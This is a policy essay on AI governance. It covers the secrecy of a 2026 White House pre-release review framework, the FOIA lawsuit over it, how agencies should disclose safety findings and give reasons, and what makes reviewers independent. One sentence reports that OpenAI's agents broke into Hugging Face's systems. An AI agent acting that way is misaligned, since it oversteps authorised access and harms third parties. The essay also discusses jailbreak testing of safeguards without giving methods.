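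(730 × 96% + 270 × 0%) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 70%,

which is where the observer started. Publication has been extremely informative and has not raised average confidence at all. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any honest evidence whose content the audience can't predict. An experimenter who averaged over the good and bad news would report that transparency had no effect.

Disclosing bad news can raise trust in officials, and the best evidence for this comes from vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), by Petersen, Bor, Jørgensen and colleagues, reports preregistered experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read specific information about a vaccine's advantages or drawbacks, and others read a vague, reassuring message. Learning of the drawbacks made people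 less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. The vague message did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered their trust and strengthened their belief in conspiracy theories.

Health officials lose something when people refuse a good vaccine, but an agency that admits a model's weakness may lose nothing, since it presumably wants people to use that model more carefully. It should still expect complaints from the developer, which could lose sales. The researchers measured reactions to single messages, so they could not show that trust gained this way lasts or would survive a serious accident.

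### What people infer from silence

An audience can also learn something when an agency withholds a result. Suppose an agency has a real security reason to withhold one result in five, whether good or bad, and it publishes the remaining passes but hides all the failures. Of the 1,000 models, it would publish nothing about 146 that passed and all 270 that failed. Only 140 of those 416 models are safe, so an observer who understands the agency's habits should lower their belief that a model is safe from 70% to about 34% when the agency publishes nothing about it.

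If the agency instead commits in advance to publishing failures as well as passes, it will withhold only 200 results, 140 of them for safe models. An observer who sees no result will then still think the model is 70% likely to be safe, because silence no longer suggests a failure. In practice, bad results will need to be kept secret more often than good ones, since a failed test may reveal a weakness that can still be exploited, so silence will always look a little worse than this. The agency also has to convince people that it applies its rule honestly. It can do that by letting an outsider check its reasons for withholding results, even if the outsider can't publish the results.

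It matters when a government decides what to keep secret, because officials who decide case by case will know each result before they judge whether it is sensitive. Even an honest official will more readily see a security risk in an embarrassing report than in a flattering one.

### The framework of August 2026

Axios reported that White House staff did not let anyone scan or photograph the finished framework when they went through it with selected companies on August 4, so even people in those companies have had to rely largely on memory.

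Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios that it covers closed-source models (those whose developers don't release the underlying files) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and one source described the definition of a covered model as the government in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". During the 30-day review, the developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

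If that is accurate, the secrecy partly hides how little of a rule there is. Outsiders also learned from leaks that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release. Companies had been able to send back edits to a draft, but nobody else could point out this gap, which became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

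The government gave its reasons for secrecy late, and they changed. In August an unnamed official conceded that the material was unclassified but said that did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios reporting quoted in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Trump's order does not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). But it classifies only the process for measuring how good models are at hacking. Fortune (2026) could not tell whether officials were worried about national security or did not want to hear from outside experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the most important technology in the world could not have "secret, voluntary rules". The White House also would not say who had seen the text or when companies would start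 using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

Secrecy also kept out people with access to classified material. On the day the companies saw the framework, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, and four Democratic colleagues were pressing the administration to explain its standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner's post gives him that access, so the need to hide things from adversaries doesn't explain why he had to ask.

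### The lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal authority. The Act lets anyone request government records, subject to listed exemptions. The group sued on September 1. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

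The group asked the judge for a quick order, arguing that others needed to see the rules soon. California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, investors were committing money under rules they could not read, and independent evaluators were studying the same weaknesses as the government. Its lawyers added that the review was applying rules to each model that the public could not examine in time to matter.

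The White House science office answered by mid-September with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages showed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. "Conspiracy theorists might start to wonder what the government is hiding," he wrote. Petersen and colleagues had found that vague messages about vaccines had much the same effect.

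Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and in September the government agreed to a process for answering it. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, wrote on behalf of the agencies that they would release none of the 30 records they had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents of the government's index.

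| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

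The case for hiding the partners' names is fairly strong. The government explained that it had derived them from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and publishing them could help a thief find out who has a powerful hacking model.

The grounds for withholding the framework are weaker. The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The national security exemption protects only properly classified records, and in August an official had called the material unclassified. Officials may have classified the text later, or that official may have been speaking loosely. The 2015 law protects information that companies share about cyber threats, and it isn't obvious why it would cover rules that the government wrote for companies.

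The exemption for internal communications exists so staff can give frank advice. In a 1975 case about the National Labor Relations Board, the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use the exemption to withhold final opinions that serve as their working law. Government lawyers could reply that a voluntary framework isn't law, and that the separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. On that view, calling the reviews voluntary also makes it easier to keep their rules secret.

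The government also said that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. This claim is hard to believe about the framework, because Trump had already published its outline in his order, including the 30 days of early access and the use of trusted partners. As of November 6, the White House had not released the text, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### The argument over publishing the rules

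A coalition of 28 organizations (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*) wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the White House AI framework. The coalition included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. The groups wrote that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted, they also asked the government to develop the framework openly. These groups disagree about how much to regulate technology companies, so their agreement suggests that people can want the rules published even when they disagree about what the rules should be.

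The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) makes a better case for secrecy than the administration had made by then. Capable adversaries would learn from a published framework what reviewers check and what they miss, and governments routinely withhold security tests for that reason. The article responds that the government can publish who conducts a review, and on what timetable, without publishing the tests.

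Most of the framework, as sources describe it, would not help anyone steal or misuse a model. This includes the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the division of work between offices. Detailed instructions for storing unreleased models might help, but an official can black out those lines and publish the rest. Secrecy also does little to stop the people in the best position to evade a review, because the developers who already know the rules include the companies with the most to gain from finding loopholes.

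### What CAISI publishes

CAISI's test reports would be more direct evidence than anything in the framework. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Tests on these versions show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, while tests on the finished product show how hard those safeguards are to break. A finding that safeguards are adequate needs both kinds of test, and an agency that publishes results from only one should say which.

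In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to justify the pause. His letter, posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), is mainly about evaluations of propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing these results, although the administration's own AI plan had directed it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

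CAISI had not stopped publishing altogether. In July it and Britain's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. Khanna cites this assessment himself. So the evidence supports a complaint that CAISI was publishing selectively.

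Selective publication is arguably worse for credibility. The government published a poor result for a Chinese competitor, but the public learned only from Anthropic what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI may have a good reason, since it tests American models under agreements with their developers and may need permission to publish its findings. But a cynic will notice that the published result suited the government and American companies, and without a publication policy, CAISI can't show that it would have published a bad result for an American model.

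### Sorting the file

For each safety finding, an agency should ask what an attacker could do with it that they can't do already. If the answer is nothing, it should publish the finding. If the danger lies in the details, it can publish a summary. If the danger will pass once someone repairs a weakness, it should publish later but announce the date now, because a delay without a date tends to become permanent. A well-known precedent in software security is Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software and normally gives those companies 90 days to make repairs before it discloses the details. The agency should show the remaining findings only to cleared reviewers, whose word will reassure people only if officials and developers have no power over them.

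Officials may have reasons other than national security to withhold something, such as protecting a developer's trade secrets or encouraging frank advice from staff. Those reasons can be legitimate, but officials should state them openly. If an agency cites national security every time it withholds something, the public will probably doubt the claim even when it is true.

The agency can write a public document and a classified annex. Senators asked for this format in an August letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), which requested an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary". Staff who draft the public document first have to justify each item they move to the annex. The agency should also publish a list of those items, with a reason for each, much like the index that the administration produced for Protect Democracy only after a lawsuit.

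| Item | Treatment | Security reason for holding anything back |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules:** models covered, standard, steps, deadlines, legal authority | Publish | None |
| **Rules:** storage and access controls for unreleased models | Summarize | Details could help someone steal a model |
| **Rules:** test questions and scoring method for hacking ability | Show only to cleared reviewers; publish the subjects tested | Developers could train a model to pass, and attackers could learn what testers miss |
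| **Evidence:** model version, hours of testing, rate of successful bypasses, comparison with other models | Publish | None, if the figures don't identify a technique |
| **Evidence:** a working jailbreak | Delay until the developer has fixed it and other affected developers have had time to act | Attackers could copy it |
| **Evidence:** a jailbreak that nobody can fix | Show only to cleared reviewers; publish that a serious weakness remains | Attackers could use it indefinitely |
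| **Evidence:** results with safeguards removed | Summarize | Transcripts could contain usable attack code |
| **Evidence:** intelligence about who might misuse the model | Show only to cleared reviewers | It could expose sources |
| **Deliberations:** drafts, legal advice and staff emails | Show only to cleared reviewers | Usually none; the reason is frank advice |
| **Deliberations:** serious disagreement among testers | Summarize | The details may point to a live weakness |
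| **Decision:** the finding, permitted users, risk covered, what testers did not check, and conditions for reopening | Publish | None; describe any open weakness without the method |
| **Decision:** names of trusted partners | Publish the criteria and the number now; delay the names until general release | Thieves could target organizations that hold a restricted model |
| **Decision:** list of withheld items, with reasons | Publish | None, if the descriptions are general |

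## Writing the reasons for a finding

Along with the finding, the public document should give a *reasoned explanation*, which links the evidence and the rule to the conclusion. A very short one could read: "Our standard is that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. Testers tried 300 times to get exploit code from the model and failed every time. The safeguards are therefore adequate."

Readers can check this for themselves. If 1% of attacks really succeeded, and each attempt was independent of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

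0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the result is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If the testers had made only 50 attempts, the chance of seeing nothing but failures would be about 61%, and readers would know that the conclusion did not follow. They could also object that 1% is too lax, or that the testers were less skilled than real attackers. They can do none of this if an official writes only that the safeguards are "appropriate".

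Giving reasons also limits the official's later decisions. An official who clears one model because 300 attacks on it failed will have trouble refusing the next developer whose model does as well. Publishing reasons is a sign of good faith too, because it gives critics something to disprove, which an official who decided out of loyalty would rather avoid. But it is a weak sign if nobody can expose a bad reason.

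### Officials who have to explain themselves

Edward Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, built a theory of government on these effects in *The Reasoning State* (2022). According to Stack's summary in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, voters can judge whether they share a broad goal, but not whether Congress's detailed choices serve them or some special interest. Congress therefore writes the goals into law and leaves the details to agencies, which have to work more openly, give reasons and defend them in court. On this account, Congress delegates partly because people have better grounds to believe an agency's decisions than those of Congress.

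Stiglitz's *Bureaucratic Reasoning* tests part of the theory in experiments on people who had a duty to act in someone else's interest. It reports that requiring them to give reasons made them much more faithful to that duty, but mainly if someone reviewed the reasons for reasonableness. An agency should therefore expect much less benefit from publishing reasons that nobody has the power to reject.

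He then asked observers what they thought of the decisions. Stiglitz (2022) reports in *Reasoning Dividends*, a chapter of the book, that both the decisions and the procedure around them increased trust. Stack adds that reasons improved observers' opinions most when a decision looked dubious. That should worry anyone who wants belief to follow the evidence. A decision can look dubious because it is bad or because it is surprising but right, and reasons could help an official defend either. In the experiments, the requirement to give reasons also made the decisions better, so the extra trust was at least partly deserved.

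There is also some evidence from real officials. Federal contracting officials had to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition, but only above a set value. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) used this threshold to separate the effect of the requirement from other changes, and found that it made officials substantially more likely to open a contract to competition, as the law intended. The requirement also seems to have reduced the number of contracts and changed which firms won them.

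Sophisticated parties also structured contracts to avoid the threshold, presumably so they wouldn't have to explain them. An AI agency could avoid giving reasons by denying that it has made a decision, as a White House official did over GPT-5.6. A duty to give reasons should therefore apply whenever officials test a model and its release changes as a result, whatever they call the process.

### What American law requires

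Congress can pass a law without explaining it, but American agencies normally have to justify their decisions when they make them. Two Supreme Court cases set the standard for those justifications.

The Securities and Exchange Commission stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought while the company was reorganizing, citing principles from earlier court cases. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those cases did not support the order, and it refused to uphold the order on grounds the commission had not relied on. The commission then reached the same result, this time basing it on its own experience and the aims of the statute, and the Court upheld the order in 1947.

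A US agency dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Court said an agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

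If these cases had governed the June 12 order, a court would have judged it on the grounds Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on at the time, not on what officials later told Axios or posted on X. Lutnick would also have had to explain why he shut out every foreign user instead of choosing a narrower measure.

But those cases do not govern export-control decisions. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agency procedure (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)). Apart from some penalty cases, Commerce does not have to invite comments on a new control, hold a formal hearing, or give a brief statement of its grounds when it refuses a request. The exemption also covers the sections that let courts strike down arbitrary decisions, which are the basis of *State Farm*. Under the text of the statute, Lutnick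 did not have to give the public reasons for any of his three letters.

A company can still argue in court that the secretary exceeded the powers Congress gave him or violated the Constitution, but winning such a case is much harder than showing that his reasons were poor. The Freedom of Information Act applies despite the exemption, but officials who never wrote down their reasons have no record of them to release.

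The statute does require two kinds of explanation to Congress. The president has to tell two committees the "intent and rationale" of any proposed change to the export regulations. Lutnick used an existing regulation, so his letters did not trigger this requirement. The secretary also has to report to Congress by December 31 each year on the previous fiscal year, including how well export controls addressed threats to national security. The report due at the end of 2026 covers June, so members who never got a full answer can look for one there.

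Congress presumably wanted export officials to be able to act fast and keep secrets. Speed is a reason to let them explain a decision a few days later, and secrecy is a reason to let them withhold some evidence, but neither justifies never explaining the decision. In Stiglitz's theory, Congress delegates power in order to make decisions believable, but here it left out the duties that were supposed to make them believable. Commerce could still voluntarily promise to meet the *State Farm* standard, but that would be less convincing than a statutory duty. As Noll describes the theory in *Reasoning for Votes*, voters find a commitment to reasoned decisions more credible when statutes and courts enforce it.

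### Reasons that only look like reasons

If people accept any explanation with the word "because" in it, an agency can persuade them without giving real reasons. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known evidence that they do. Experimenters asked 120 people at a university copying machine in New York to let them use it first. They gave some people no reason, told others "because I'm in a rush", and gave the rest the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

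When the favor was small, 60% of people agreed with no reason given, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the favor was large, meaning the experimenter had more pages to copy than the other person, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically to the form of a small request but think about the content of a large one.

The study is too small to support much of this. Its famous result compares 14 people out of 15 with 9 out of 15. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates that this 33-point gain has a standard error of 14 points. The difference between the gains for small and large favors is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19, so the study can't reliably show that empty reasons work better for small favors.

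In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) ran three more copying-machine studies and did not reproduce the result. People were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt really sick, which suggests they were listening to the reason. Langer's group replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is a much weaker claim than the popular version of the study, in which any reason is enough to get people to agree.

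A much larger German experiment is closer to what an agency does. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people official decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a university. They varied the reasons and whether a person or a computer had decided. Participants rated the fairness of the decisions on a 7-point scale.

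| Reason given | Example from the daycare letter | Gain over no reason, human decision | Gain over no reason, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The decision followed the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the centers selected | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the decision | The mother could have had an offer if she had considered centers further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
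| What caused the decision | The centers she chose had no places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The empty reason had a small effect, but reasons about the particular case had about twice that effect when a human decided and about four times that effect when a computer did. For university admissions decided by a human, however, the empty reason worked about as well as the specific ones.

Lutnick's statement that "appropriate safeguards are in place" is close to the empty reason in this experiment, so being more specific would probably have helped. But the participants couldn't check what they read, so a false but specific reason would presumably have scored as well as a true one.

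The decisions were also routine, and nobody in the experiment disputed the official's motives. In *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, Robison (2021) tested the effect of disputing an official's motives. In the first of his three preregistered experiments, Americans read about a state legislator who had voted to cut school funding in his own district. Some read his explanation that the change would make funding fairer across the state. Others also read a critic's suggestion that his campaign donors would profit. The later experiments used a fictional legislator who voted to raise electricity prices and two real senators who had changed their positions.

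An explanation on its own improved people's opinion of the politician in only two of the four cases. In all four, people thought less of him when a critic suggested a selfish motive than when they read only his explanation. In three, they thought even less of him than if he had explained nothing. In the two experiments with fictional legislators, even a critic with little credibility, such as an electoral rival, cancelled the benefit of explaining. Criticism also affected the opinions of members of the politician's own party.

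Any finding about Anthropic will meet this kind of suspicion. But the politicians in Robison's study justified their votes with their intentions or the benefits they expected, which readers could not check. If officials publish the 300 failed attacks and other people can repeat the test, a critic who says they cleared the model as a favor still has to account for those results. Robison did not study reasons that readers can check, so an agency should test them in a survey experiment that includes a critic.

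### The June 26 letter as a reasoned finding

The table below rewrites Lutnick's June 26 letter as a reasoned finding. The middle column uses only public facts, mostly passages quoted by Semafor and in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Some of the unknowns may be covered in parts of the letter that reporters did not quote.

| Part of the finding | What public facts support | Unknown |
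|---|---|---|
| Question | Can Anthropic give Mythos 5, without an export license, to more than 100 named US institutions, their foreign employees and its own? Fable 5 and all other users are outside the question | Why these institutions qualified and others did not |
| Standard | The original controls cited an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so the test is presumably whether that risk is now acceptable | What level of risk is acceptable; whether the same standard applies to other developers |
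| Tests | Commerce evaluated "diversion risks" | Who did the evaluation, what they tried, and for how long |
| Results | Talks with Anthropic made "significant progress" | All test results; what had changed since June 12; how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak |
| Remaining risk | Mythos 5 has fewer cybersecurity safeguards than Fable 5; officials had suspected an earlier recipient of Mythos of ties to China | How likely it is that an insider or intruder at an approved institution could misuse the model, and how much harm that could do |
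| Dissent | Nothing | Whether any tester, official or agency disagreed |
| Conditions | Only listed institutions get access; Anthropic will work with the government on protocols, standards and releases; Lutnick can change the list "at any time" | What the protocols require; what the institutions have to do; what would make Lutnick reconsider |
| Expiry | Nothing | Whether the permission has an end date |

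Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass filled none of these gaps when he told Semafor that the department had "worked diligently to ensure America remains the global leader in AI". That goal may explain why the department moved quickly, but it is not a reason to think the safeguards were adequate.

Filling in the table also shows that the argument is missing a step. The complaint that led to the controls was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, yet Lutnick first released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. He was probably relying on who the users were. If so, the most relevant evidence is about how officials vetted the institutions, how the institutions protect their accounts, and how Anthropic would notice if someone stole one. Lutnick could have written, without giving away any secrets, "We consider this model safe enough for these users because we have checked them, and we have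 not reached a view on wider release."

The German experiment suggests adding a sentence about what would have changed the decision. For example, Commerce could say that it would have kept the license requirement for any institution that did not log its employees' use of the model. This helps institutions left off the list and gives critics a specific claim to check.

Giving a reason also provisionally commits the department to act the same way in other cases the reason covers, a point Stack cites from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. If vetting the users was enough for Mythos 5, OpenAI could have asked why the same checks would not allow it to expand the limited release of GPT-5.6 that it began that day. Stack notes that Stiglitz did not test whether giving reasons makes officials keep their word later. Lutnick avoided the commitment by giving no reason for his choice of institutions.

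The entry for dissent should answer the strongest objections, not just list them. Bernstein argues in *Credible Reasoning, Contestation, and Dynamic Preference Production* that credible reasoning is not enough, and that government should also take account of competing values and viewpoints. She and Cristina Rodríguez interviewed staff across the federal government, who described constant arguments over reasons among career officials, political appointees and outside groups. The staff thought these arguments made it hard for anyone to impose a decision from the top. If a finding went through such arguments but doesn't mention them, the public can't see that this check took place.

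The testers should write the entries on tests, results and remaining risk before the cabinet secretary decides. In survey experiments, Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians relied more on their prior political attitudes when they had to justify their evaluations (*Motivated reasoning and policy information*). A secretary who drafts the whole explanation may therefore just produce a better defense of what he already wanted. If he rejects the testers' conclusion, he should leave their entries unchanged and explain his disagreement under his own name.

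## Choosing independent reviewers

Letting testers write part of the finding won't reassure many cynics if a secretary can replace them whenever he dislikes their results. *Independent review* means examination by people whom neither the deciding official nor the company can appoint, pay, silence or dismiss at will. In the polls described earlier, Americans preferred independent experts to officials or companies as judges of AI safety, but the pollsters did not ask what makes an expert independent. Officials use the word loosely. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, worked for the commerce secretary, but he praised "independent, rigorous measurement science" when CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026, according to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

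### Six tests of independence

An agency can ask six questions about anyone it proposes as a reviewer.

1. Who appoints the reviewer? Someone who picks a new reviewer for every case can always pick a friendly one.
2. Who pays? A reviewer who needs the same client next year has a reason to be kind this year.
3. Who grants access? A reviewer who sees only what the developer hands over can be honest and still wrong.
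4. Who decides what the reviewer may publish? An objection that stays in a file does nothing for the public.
5. Who can dismiss the reviewer, or decline to hire them again?
6. Who can overturn the finding? A reviewer without this power can still be useful if the official has to answer objections in public. A reviewer who has it becomes the real decision maker, and people will start asking who reviews the reviewer.

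The answers matter a great deal to a cynic. In the earlier numerical example, an observer was only 20% sure that the official was honest, so a clearance for a friendly company raised their belief that its model was safe only from 70% to 74%. Suppose a reviewer now publicly objects to nine out of ten unsafe models that a partial official clears, and never objects to a safe one. Of 1,000 models, 700 are safe and go through without an objection. If the official is honest, his tests miss 30 of the 300 unsafe models, and the reviewer, who sees the same results, misses them too. If he is partial, he clears all 300 and the reviewer lets 30 through. Either way, the observer's belief after a clearance without an objection should be

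700 ÷ (700 + 30) ≈ 96%.

But the observer may also doubt the reviewer. If they think there is an even chance that the reviewer is a puppet who never objects, they expect a partial official to get 165 unsafe models through on average. Allowing for the 20% chance that the official is impartial, they expect 138. Their belief that an approved model is safe then rises only to 700 ÷ 838, or about 84%. If they are sure that the reviewer is a puppet, it stays at 74%.

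### How the available reviewers do

| Reviewer | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | Who grants access | What becomes public | Power over a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The administration | Commerce Department | Developers, by voluntary agreement | What the administration allows | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British government | Developers, by voluntary agreement | What the institute chooses, within its agreements | None |
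| Auditor hired under the September 2026 accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | No rule | None |
| Government-licensed private verifier, as in recent bills | Government licenses; developer hires | Developer | Developer; classified material is harder to get | Must report imminent catastrophic risks to the commerce secretary | Secretary decides |
| Expert advisory committee | Usually the agency head | Agency | Agency | Most meetings are open by law | Advice only |
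| Inspector general of a cabinet department | President, with Senate consent to appointments | Congress | Department must open its records | Most reports | Recommendations only |
| Federal court | President and Senate appoint for life; Congress can impeach | Congress, which cannot cut a judge's pay | Judge can order the parties to produce evidence | Nearly all opinions | Can overturn |

CAISI is a poor choice to review the commerce secretary's findings because it is part of his department, and its recent turnover makes it a worse one. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job of running CAISI in April 2026 after four days, according to an August letter by Ro Khanna posted by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Fall took over and resigned in July after three months, leaving the director of NIST in charge temporarily. Khanna wrote that many people blamed Burns's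 removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and he cited press reports that the White House had also forced Fall out. Khanna is a Democrat criticizing a Republican administration, and his account of the motives is secondhand. But three people ran CAISI between April and August, and a cynic will assume that the next director will be afraid to displease the White House.

None of this suggests that anyone altered a test result. Developers do not pay CAISI's testers, and evaluators from other agencies can join their work, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. CAISI could do the testing while someone else reviews it, but it would need more money. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he thinks is too little to assess models systematically. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million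 a year.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry, so no American official can appoint or dismiss its staff. That makes it a better reviewer of the US government's findings than CAISI. However, no law requires AI developers, most of which are American, to give it access, so it depends on their goodwill. It would also be a poor reviewer of the British government's findings.

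Government lawyers and auditors can review officials' conduct, but little else. An inspector general could establish whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick had seen CAISI's results when he signed his letters in June. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

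Judges meet the criteria on appointment, pay and dismissal more easily than anyone else in the table. However, they can act only when somebody sues, and they generally review whether an official's reasoning was acceptable, without rerunning the safety tests. In export-control cases, Congress has removed most of the grounds for even that limited review.

The bills to license private verifiers are meant to get around the shortage of government testers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed such verifiers in their draft Great American AI Act in June 2026 and in the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Sexton describes it, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can then suspend or restrict the model. Supporters hope private companies will be quicker than an agency and less exposed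 to political pressure. But the secretary would still be exposed to that pressure when deciding whether to act. Sexton also points out that neither bill requires anyone to judge, before release, whether a model should be sold. And developers would pay the verifiers, an arrangement that economists have studied closely in another industry.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on what happens when plants lose that control.

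They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one, plants went on hiring auditors as before. In the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technicians repeated a random selection of the measurements soon afterward.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that matched the repeat measurements.

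To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers sent technicians to those plants too. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many false readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors wanted plants to look legal without reporting suspiciously low pollution.

These figures show that a clean report was weak evidence that a plant was within the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 had a clean report and 41 were within the limit. If auditors passed all 41, a plant with a clean report had a 41 ÷ 93, or about 44%, chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for plants overall.

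Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as meeting a limit that it broke. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. An agency that copied only the random assignment might see much less improvement. AI audits are also harder to check than the audits in Gujarat, where everyone agreed on what to measure and on the legal limit, and a second technician could check a chimney the next day. An AI auditor who reports that safeguards are "robust" may be impossible to prove wrong. To copy the repeat checks, an agency would first have to require auditors to report specific results, such as how many of 300 attacks succeeded.

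Still, Gujarat is strong evidence against relying on professional ethics. Wanting a plant's business next year may be enough to make an auditor distort a reading, even if the auditor owns no shares in the plant and takes no bribe.

### Whom people believe

People do not necessarily trust accurate reviewers. Duflo and colleagues did not ask whether the plants' neighbors believed the audits, so an agency needs other evidence on whether the public believes reviewers. Research on vaccines is the closest match, because officials announce that a vaccine is safe and few people can check for themselves.

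In July 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked 1,971 American adults to choose between hypothetical vaccines whose features varied at random (*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2020).

| Change in the vaccine's description | Effect on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| 90% effective instead of 50% | +16 percentage points |
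| Endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of President Trump | +9 |
| Serious side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 |
| Endorsed by the World Health Organization instead of President Trump | +6 |
| Emergency authorization instead of full approval by the Food and Drug Administration | −3 |

Who endorsed the vaccine mattered to people about as much as a hundredfold cut in serious side effects, and three times as much as the legal status of its approval. For an AI finding, this suggests putting the reviewers' names and employers in the announcement and leaving the legal category for later in the document.

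It also suggests that a politician's name can reduce belief in a finding, as in Verasight's small test with Senator Sanders. But the effects are averages over people of both parties, and the researchers compared the health bodies with Trump rather than with no endorser at all. Participants also had only the endorser's name to go on, so a respected body would have raised their confidence just as much in a bad vaccine, unless they thought the body would refuse to endorse one. The agency should therefore run the flawed-finding test described earlier before it pays for a prestigious panel.

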